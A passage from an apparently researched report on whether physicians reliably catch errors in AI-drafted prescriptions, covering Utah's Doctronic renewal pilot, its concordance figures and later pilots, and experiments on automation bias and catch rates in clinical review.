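The second physicians upheld about a third of the objections, far more than the 9% expected if the objections were random. The first physicians' objections were therefore probably not random, though the second physicians may have been influenced if they knew that a colleague had objected. Some of the other two-thirds may have been needless requests for more information. A second opinion is a sensible way to resolve objections, but it can't uncover a renewal that the AI recommended and the first physician wrongly approved.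 That is the worst outcome for patients, because nothing else in phase one is likely to stop the prescription before it reaches the pharmacist.

The same limitation affects the state's evidence on risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, reports that Doctronic analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, with ratings ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Both findings are mildly reassuring, but a mistaken approval would not have been among the disagreements, and a patient who stays on an unsuitable drug for another 90 days may not notice any harm to report.

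The slides for the medical board make a stronger claim, that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a better standard than a fixed percentage, because competent doctors differ over renewals and no system could agree with all of them. Measuring how often physicians agree with each other requires two of them to judge the same cases independently, including cases the first would approve. In the second readings that Fierce Healthcare describes, the two physicians agreed only about a third of the time, because those readings covered only cases the first had objected to. The state must have used other data for its comparison, but the slides don't describe that data.

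Doctronic could make the second reading much more informative by mixing a random sample of approved renewals with the disputed ones and sending them all to the second physician without revealing the first physician's decision. The state could then use the second physician's objections to the approved renewals to estimate how many renewals the first physician mistakenly approves.

### What 250 cases can show

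If physicians reviewed 250 independent cases in phase one and found no wrong renewals, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate would still be 1.2% by the rule of three, or 600 wrong renewals a year at a volume of 50,000. Reviewing another 1,000 cases in phase two without finding an error would lower the limit to about 0.24%, or 120 a year. Reviewing only 10% of those cases, again without finding an error, would lower it to about 0.9%, or 430 a year.

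The cases aren't fully independent either. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one patient draw on much the same medical history, so they provide less evidence than one renewal each for three patients. The change from counting patients to counting prescriptions makes this problem slightly worse, but the much larger total more than makes up for it.

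Counting by medication group also hides differences within each group. The original list of cardiovascular drugs included flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, alongside common blood pressure drugs such as lisinopril. Many uneventful lisinopril renewals would provide little evidence about flecainide renewals. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

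In phase three, the monthly samples would detect a problem only slowly. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are wrong. If physicians review 5% of them, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will contain no wrong renewals. With a 10% sample, the chance is 37%. Over a year, the samples would almost certainly include some errors, but by then about 120 patients would have received a wrong renewal. The physicians would also have to recognize the errors in their samples.

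### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic's application to the state relied on a different concordance rate. The company had compared its AI with physicians in 500 urgent care visits by video or phone, and the AI's treatment plan aligned with the physician's in 99.2% of them. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the physician's in only 81% of visits. Pavelle and Oskowitz helped write the study.

These figures imply that the AI's diagnosis disagreed with the physician's in about 95 visits, but that their treatment plans disagreed in only four. So in at least 91 visits, the plans were compatible despite different diagnoses. This is plausible for some urgent care problems, since a cold and a mild sinus infection can both call for rest and painkillers. But it also suggests that the study counted broadly similar plans as aligned. Agreement at Cedars-Sinai Connect was 56.8% under Zeltzer and colleagues' much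 stricter definition. The systems and patients were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions.

The urgent care study also tested a different task from renewal. Treating a new sore throat requires working out what is wrong, whereas renewing a blood pressure drug requires noticing what has changed since the last prescription. When Doctronic's physicians reviewed actual renewals, their first-reading agreement was 91%, so the 99.2% figure was a poor predictor of the pilot's results.

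### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it was live. Its members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because the prescriber must check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and confirm that the drug still works. They warned that patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years without that assessment.

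The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. They considered the pilot already to be operating at the standard of care, and they invited the board to examine the concordance and escalation figures and help assess future proposals. A Doctronic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company was following the process as designed, with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*).

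The state's reply answers the charge that patients were in immediate danger well, provided the physicians were reading the cases. It is less convincing on the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a physician. Phase one exists to justify those renewals, but concordance is a poor test of what the board feared losing. The AI can only renew a prescription, decline it or escalate it. If a physician agrees that a patient may have another 90 days of a drug, the case counts as agreement, even if the physician would have switched the patient to a better drug at an appointment.

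The American College of Physicians made a similar point in a letter to the board's chair, writing that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication, and that concordance rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work because they often require judgments about overdue blood tests or a change in the patient's condition. In its letter, the group cited an article on the pilot by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and noted that scholars have stressed the importance of monitoring treatment and adjusting doses.

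Doctronic argues that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and Penn Medicine's yes-or-no protocols support this. The AI should therefore be compared with ordinary renewal practice, which may be quite cursory, rather than with a careful appointment. But the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so its results can't show which is safer. In its three-month report, the state also acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

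Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI, examined the legal arrangement in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the contract. In its summary of the article, Stanford Law School calls the safeguards meaningful, including physician review of the first 250 patients.

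Every renewal carries a physician's name, even in the later phases, but the state has accepted in writing that the physician may not have read the prescription. In the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who relies on the AI and whose only role is to be the named prescriber, though injured patients can still sue. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless writes in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

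### Agreement rates as a condition in later pilots

The state's later agreements do set numerical thresholds. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, reviewed before the prescriptions are issued, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall below these thresholds.

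Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on October 5, 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Nolla Health's system will prescribe new treatments for mild to moderate acne, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans that physical therapists review at first. Under the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each new prescription in the first stage. To move on, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should automatically block a prescription. Doctronic's results would meet the 95% threshold only if the state counted the 97% rather than the first reading.

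A numerical threshold makes the decision less arbitrary, but lax review makes the threshold easier to pass. The hypothetical Reviewer A, who read the drafts carefully, accepted 93% of them, so the AI would fail a 95% threshold. The same AI would pass any threshold if the physician reviewing it approved everything. For an AI with a 5% error rate to pass Legion's 98% test, physicians would have to miss more than three-fifths of its errors. The test protects patients only if someone has separately shown that the physicians catch errors.

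The acne pilot's rules partly address this. Two physicians read every case, so the second can catch a mistaken approval by the first, which the published procedure for Doctronic doesn't allow. If each physician independently catches 80% of errors, 4% get past both. In practice the share will be higher, since both physicians depend on what the AI asked the patient. The hard stops also help, because an auditor can check them against fixed rules without relying on a physician's opinion.

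Outside evaluators could supply the rest. Utah introduced them alongside the October pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). State-approved evaluators will now vet new proposals, and the office's FAQ describes independent auditors and academic health organizations reviewing decision logs and stress-testing the systems' safeguards. The state has also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). How much the evaluators add will depend on whether they reread approved cases as well as disputed ones and can consult the patient's full chart.

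The state began an independent review of Doctronic's reported data but doesn't appear to have published the results. The company's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year with state approval. As of early December, the state doesn't appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. In the last published accounts, physicians were still approving every renewal. If the agreement has lapsed, Doctronic's final report to the state, including any harm to patients, was due by late November.

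## Experiments with deliberate errors in the AI's advice

The Utah results can't show how many unsuitable renewals the physicians would have stopped, because nobody knew in advance which ones were unsuitable. In an experiment, researchers give clinicians cases with AI advice and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. Because they know which advice is wrong, they can measure the catch rate and the needless-change rate directly. Both rates are needed, since a clinician who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

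Few of these experiments concern drafted orders. The nearest ones involve prescribing and drug doses, and others use drafted replies, diagnoses or mammograms.

### Prescribing with misleading alerts

The experiment most like order review is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), by David Lyell and colleagues. It predates AI systems that draft orders, and its software only issued alerts. Its percentages are outdated, but few later experiments have such a complete design.

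Lyell and colleagues recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical school in Australia. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients by entering a list of three or eight drugs into a simulated record. Every list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the system gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

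| Alerts | Dangerous drug caught | Safe drug rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 91.7% | 5.3% |
| Misleading | 22.2% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students caught only about half of the dangerous drugs, though they knew nothing else was checking for errors. Misleading alerts cut that rate by more than half. In signal detection theory terms, d′ was about 1.5 with no alerts, 3.0 with correct ones and −1.1 with misleading ones. A negative d′ means the students objected more often to safe drugs than to dangerous ones.

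The missing alert and the false one always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A student who had just dealt with a false alarm may have thought they had found the problem on that list and stopped looking. The catch rate might have been higher if the system had given no warning at all. Still, doctors who sign drafted orders are in a similar position whenever the record's automatic checks raise no alert, because they can easily take the absence of a warning to mean that the order is safe.

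Some students overrode correct alerts, and one reason they gave was "patient usual dose". That reason would be tempting in a renewal, where the patient usually takes every drug on the list. Neither interruptions nor longer lists made the students significantly more likely to follow misleading alerts. But the longer lists were barely harder even without alerts, so this result is weak evidence about busy clinics.

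### Mistakes the AI made by itself

Errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot than the ones AI systems make. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using real mistakes made by GPT-4o. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 exam questions each. Every question described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was correct. The students divided 100 points among the drugs by how likely each seemed to be correct, then saw the AI's recommendation and divided the points again. The AI was right 73.4% of the time. On similar questions without AI, the students averaged 61.7%.

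Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the model's fluency, which was the same in both cases. They also calculated how reliable the students thought the AI was, based on how far the students moved their points. Students who saw the reasoning treated correct advice as if its source were right 88% of the time, and wrong advice as if its source were right 79% of the time. These students could distinguish correct from wrong advice to some extent, but they trusted both too much.

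Showing the AI's uncertainty did not help. When the AI gave its top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, adding an explanation lowered scores on the wrong recommendations by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when it named a single drug. Scores fell most, by 12.4 points, among able students who were suitably unsure of their own answers.

Explanations still improved overall accuracy by 3.3 points because the AI was right most of the time. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would therefore want them, even though they made reviewers more likely to follow wrong advice. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better one would make fewer errors. The overall benefit could then grow without reviewers getting any better at catching the remaining errors.

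### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Experienced doctors tested in a more realistic setting did much better than either group of students. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated ward in London with a patient mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, which the researchers had written, and chose the doses again. Finally, they decided whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's recommended doses automatically.

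Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or far too little of a drug. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract reports a higher rejection rate of 92% for unsafe recommendations and compares it with the same 29% for safe ones. The 92% includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion, but the 29% excludes them, even though physicians asked for one after 36% of the safe recommendations. The 83% is therefore the better estimate of the catch rate.

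The needless-change rate of 29% would add a lot of work in routine use. If a reviewer with these rates checked 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, the reviewer would stop about 41 of the wrong drafts and 275 of the sound ones. However, some of the changes counted as needless may have been reasonable differences of opinion, because doctors have no agreed correct dose in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely for the same patient.

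Unsafe advice also influenced the doses that physicians chose themselves. The noradrenaline dose shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Much of the difference arose because the unsafe doses were so extreme, and the physicians whose doses shifted most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion. But rejection rates would miss any such influence on replacement orders. A doctor may reject a drafted order as excessive and still write a replacement that is too high, because the draft has changed what seems normal.

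For one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision. Two junior physicians who had stopped an unsafe recommendation gave in and allowed it. The other physicians kept their decisions.

The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians fixated on the explanations beside it 94 and 75 times, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance given the small sample. Festor and colleagues report that the physicians also didn't look back at the chart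 or the monitor more after an unsafe recommendation.

The physicians probably didn't need to look back. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could see at once that the AI's dose was far from their own. A doctor approving a renewal usually hasn't made that decision beforehand. The physicians also seem to have paid extra attention because the dose looked strange, and the full-strength Bactrim in the invented example wouldn't.

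### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors were much less successful at catching errors in drafted messages. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies and edit them before "sending". Four replies contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one got a drug name wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

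In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four errors in the AI's advice. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. If Biro and colleagues had counted every edited draft as a catch, they would have reported a catch rate of around 60%, nearly double the true figure.

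In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although more than a fifth of the drafts they had just handled contained a significant error. Physicians' confidence in an assistant is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what share of errors they catch.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who wrote the replies themselves. Some of the physicians might have missed the signs of ketoacidosis even without a draft, particularly because the parent's message was the only information they had. The experiment measures how well the physicians caught errors in the drafts, but not how much the drafts contributed to the physicians' own errors.

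### Diagnoses and mammograms

AI's mistakes can mislead even doctors who have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and, for the other half, inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

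The physicians given flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which the advice was unaltered. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group did, they named the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Not everyone saw the errors, either, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*,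 have since tested whether prompts to the physician can reduce the effect.)

Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that they believed an AI had produced. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

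A doctor can also interpret a case correctly and still give the wrong order. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images and recommended what to do next after seeing an incorrect AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed the recommendation to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3%. If this pattern extends to drafted orders, asking doctors whether they agree with the AI's assessment would miss some of its influence on what they sign.

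Stated trust has the same weakness. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment rather than the AI's advice. Those dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty, which may be why the advice influenced them less.

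### What counts as automation bias

Many of these researchers attribute their results to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If a colleague wrongly writes in a referral letter that a patient has no allergies, the doctor who reads it may well prescribe the wrong antibiotic, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this view, a drop in accuracy after wrong AI advice shows that doctors use the information they receive, and using it is usually sensible.

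The trial in Pakistan is open to this objection because it compared only good AI advice with bad. It would need at least two more groups, one given the same flawed recommendations under the name of a human colleague and one given no recommendations. If the "colleague" misled physicians as much as ChatGPT did, their errors would not depend on the advice coming from an AI. If ChatGPT misled them more, the difference would be automation bias in a strict sense. The group without advice would show whether physicians do worse with flawed AI recommendations than with none. Part of the 14-point gap may exist because good advice helped the physicians who received it, and those with flawed advice didn't get that help.

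Other experiments have included a group without advice, and wrong advice appears to be worse than none. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students caught 51% of dangerous drugs unaided and 22% with misleading alerts. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians in nine US states made treatment decisions with and without inaccurate AI predictions. They were significantly less accurate with the predictions, treating more patients unnecessarily and failing more often to treat patients who needed it.

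Fewer experiments compare AI advice with human advice, and this comparison favours the objection. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice in this study made physicians significantly less accurate regardless of the label.

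But people wrote all the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, so it tested only the effect of the label. Khanna and colleagues argue that the text of AI advice also differs from what people write. People who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge, which warns the listener, whereas a language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Testing both ideas would require presenting real mistakes from doctors and from AI systems, each under both labels, which none of these experiments did.

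Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Someone shows automation bias only if the advice replaced their own search for information, and counting errors doesn't show whether it did. A physician who checked the chart, thought about the case and still found the AI's wrong answer convincing has made an honest misjudgment, which doesn't count as automation bias. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record what participants looked up as well as what they decided. Even that may not be enough. In experiments cited by Lyell and colleagues, some people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

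The dispute over why doctors miss errors doesn't change the catch rate for a hospital that relies on a doctor's signature, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to machines in particular, teaching them about AI's weaknesses should help. If any plausible wrong statement misleads them, it might be better to put the contradicting fact, such as the creatinine result, next to the dose. The results in Pakistan fit the second view a little better because the physicians had already been trained, but there was no untrained group to compare them with.

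### When patients' outcomes contradict the algorithm

A doctor who misses one error might still learn over time that an AI system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, using an invented drug for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 who were not, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

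In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, at an average of 69.5 for the labelled patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

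In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The physicians' decisions helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. They would have had to leave more of these patients untreated to discover that the label was wrong, but withholding a drug that a patient might need is hard to justify. Doctors who usually sign drafted orders have the same difficulty, because they rarely see what would have happened without the orders.

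The experiment's artificial setup favoured the AI. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated, so following it at first was reasonable. In practice, doctors can check the algorithm's advice against the patient's history. But they also get much worse feedback, since a patient who does badly on an unsuitable drug may take months to show it and may see another doctor.

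### The catch rates side by side

The table leaves out the Pakistani trial and the experiments with the invented drug because they did not measure a catch rate. For mammograms, "caught" means the radiologist chose the right category despite a wrong suggestion.

| Task and source | Reviewers | How often the advice was wrong | Errors caught | Sound advice changed or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
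| Prescribing with misleading alerts, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | 120 medical students | One missed danger and one false alarm per list | 22% | 64% |
| Intensive care doses, Festor and colleagues | 38 physicians | 2 of 6 cases | 83% | 29% |
| Drafted replies, Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% | Not reported |
| Mammogram ratings, Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images, after 10 correct ones | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 18% to 20% |
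| Short clinical cases, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* | Mostly nurses | Not reported | 50% | Not reported |

If 5% of drafts were wrong, a reviewer with the intensive care physicians' catch rate would sign 8 or 9 wrong drafts for every 1,000 drafts reviewed. A reviewer with the catch rate of the physicians who reviewed drafted replies would sign about 33.

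Several features of the intensive care experiment could explain its high catch rate. The physicians examined each patient and committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. The unsafe doses were extreme. The researchers also asked directly whether the physician would stop the recommendation, which invites objections more than an "approve" button does. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which feature mattered most.

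Orders drafted from a visit partly share the first of these features, but renewals usually don't, so doctors will probably catch fewer of the errors in renewals.

### How far the results apply to real review

In these experiments, typically between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so doctors reviewing a good commercial product could well catch a smaller share than the participants did. Raising the error rate is hard to avoid, though, because at a rate of 1%, Festor and colleagues would have needed about 7,600 simulated cases instead of 228 to observe 76 wrong drafts.

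Written cases also make checking easier than it is at work. They fit on a page or two and contain the facts the reader needs, whereas in a real chart the relevant result may be several screens away or missing. Physicians in Festor and colleagues' study were under no time pressure and took about five minutes per patient, while Penn Medicine's doctors have one to three minutes for a renewal request. But written cases also remove some safeguards, because the doctor can't telephone the patient, remember how the last course of treatment went or count on a pharmacist to query the dose.

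Participants know that researchers are watching them, which should make them more careful than usual, but they also know that no patient will be harmed, which could make them less careful. The second effect may be large, since the Toronto oncologists chose the algorithm's radiotherapy plans less often once real patients were involved. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this from other fields. Nine of the 13 experiments it reviewed found automation bias, but five of those nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The experienced radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings are an exception.

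The samples of physicians and errors are both small. With 20 physicians, a 65% miss rate for one error is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. Adding physicians would narrow that range, but the experiment would still cover only four errors. If Biro and colleagues had chosen four others, the average catch rate might have been very different. Researchers also tend to choose clear-cut errors because they need an answer key. Many mistakes in real orders are matters of degree, such as an antibiotic course that is a few days too long, and reviewers may be less willing to change those.

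A catch rate also doesn't measure much of what clinicians want from an assistant. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. Doctors may reliably catch a tool's errors and still find that the tool isn't worth the time it takes to check.

Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by seeding known errors among the drafts that doctors review in their ordinary work. They would still have to decide which errors to seed, and the experiments so far offer little guidance on omissions. The prescribing and intensive care experiments tested wrong drugs, wrong doses and dangerous combinations that appeared on the screen. None of the experiments left a necessary order out of a drafted list to see whether the doctor would add it, although omissions made up more than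 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The catch rate for a missing blood test, like the one the woman on warfarin needed, is therefore unknown.

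## Error rates with and without the assistant

A catch rate measures what reviewers do with wrong drafts. It doesn't show whether patients get fewer wrong orders than they would if the doctor worked without the AI, or if nobody checked the AI's drafts at all. Answering those questions takes four error rates for the same kind of order:

- Clinician alone: the share of orders that are wrong when a clinician writes them without AI.
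- AI alone: the share that would be wrong if someone signed every draft as it stood. This is the draft error rate, p.
- Reviewed AI: the share that are wrong after a clinician has checked and edited the drafts.
- Clinician after withdrawal: the share that are wrong when a clinician who is used to the assistant has to work without it.

Suppose two clinics know all four rates:

| Wrong orders per 1,000 | Clinic A | Clinic B |
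|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80 | 40 |
| AI alone | 50 | 60 |
| Reviewed AI | 55 | 50 |
| Clinician after withdrawal | 100 | 40 |

The assistant helps patients in Clinic A, where doctors made 80 errors without it and reviewed drafts contain 55. However, review adds five errors to the 50 that would remain if the doctors signed every draft unread, because they correct 20 wrong drafts but introduce errors into 25 correct ones. In Clinic B, review is worth doing because it cuts the errors from 60 to 50. But the doctors made only 40 errors before the clinic had the assistant, so the clinic would do better without it.

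Researchers have to compare AI-drafted orders that a clinician has reviewed with orders from clinicians working alone to find out whether the assistant helps, and with unreviewed AI orders to find out whether review adds anything. Most trials make only one of these comparisons.

The formula for the residual error rate, p(1 − d), leaves out the drafts that reviewers spoil. If h is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer makes wrong, the full rate is:

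error rate of reviewed AI = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

Many needless changes are harmless rewording, so the share of sound drafts that reviewers spoil, h, is normally much smaller than the needless-change rate, f. Review reduces errors only if pd is larger than (1 − p)h, where p is the draft error rate and d is the catch rate. If p is 5% and d is 40%, review reduces errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than 2.1% of sound drafts. If p falls to 1% and d stays the same, the limit falls to 0.4%, because there are fewer errors to fix and more sound drafts to spoil.

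The error rate after withdrawal matters whenever the software is down. Using it as the baseline can also make the assistant look more effective than it is. If Clinic A measured its doctors' unaided work only after they had got used to the assistant, it would find 100 errors instead of 80 and credit the assistant with preventing 45 instead of 25.

### Suggested orders in simulated hospital cases

*OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) compared physicians' orders with and without an automatic recommender. The recommender is older and doesn't use a language model, but unlike most assistants in published trials, it deals with orders. It had learned from the records of more than 74,000 hospital patients which orders tend to go together. It showed the physician up to 20 suggested orders and updated the list after each choice. Physicians had to pick orders from the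 list rather than review a finished draft.

Forty-three physicians at Stanford each treated five simulated patients, with conditions such as meningitis and a blood clot in the lung. The recommender was on for three randomly chosen cases and off for the other two. The simulated patients got better or worse depending on the orders. Four physicians from the research team scored the orders for each case from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate).

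The physicians used at least one suggestion in 127 of the 129 cases (98%) where the recommender was on. Yet the average score per order was about the same with and without it (a difference of −0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.20). The interval is narrow for a 20-point scale, so the trial was big enough to detect a large improvement.

Physicians used the assistant almost universally, with no measured gain in the appropriateness of each order. One likely reason is that they would have ordered many of the suggested items anyway. For example, they ordered a standard blood count in 79% to 98% of attempts, depending on the case.

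The recommender led physicians to place 9% more orders, a median of 16 per case compared with 15, with 10% fewer clicks. The total score per case rose by 6%, as expected if the extra orders were mostly reasonable, because the total adds up the scores of all the orders. The number of useful orders also seemed to rise slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. A menu like this might remind doctors of a test they had forgotten, but it might equally encourage unnecessary tests. Kumar and colleagues warn that one extra order per case could add up to a significant cost across a health system.

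Of the physicians, 96% agreed that the recommender would be useful in their job. The trial had no AI-alone arm, in which the panel would have scored the software's top suggestions as if someone had ordered them all. It therefore can't show how much the physicians improved on the list by choosing from it.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult on real patients. The clinician writes the notes, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions, and a language model checks them, which reverses the usual roles. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They worked with OpenAI, which made the model (GPT-4o), paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

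Whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns green, yellow or red. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to act on.

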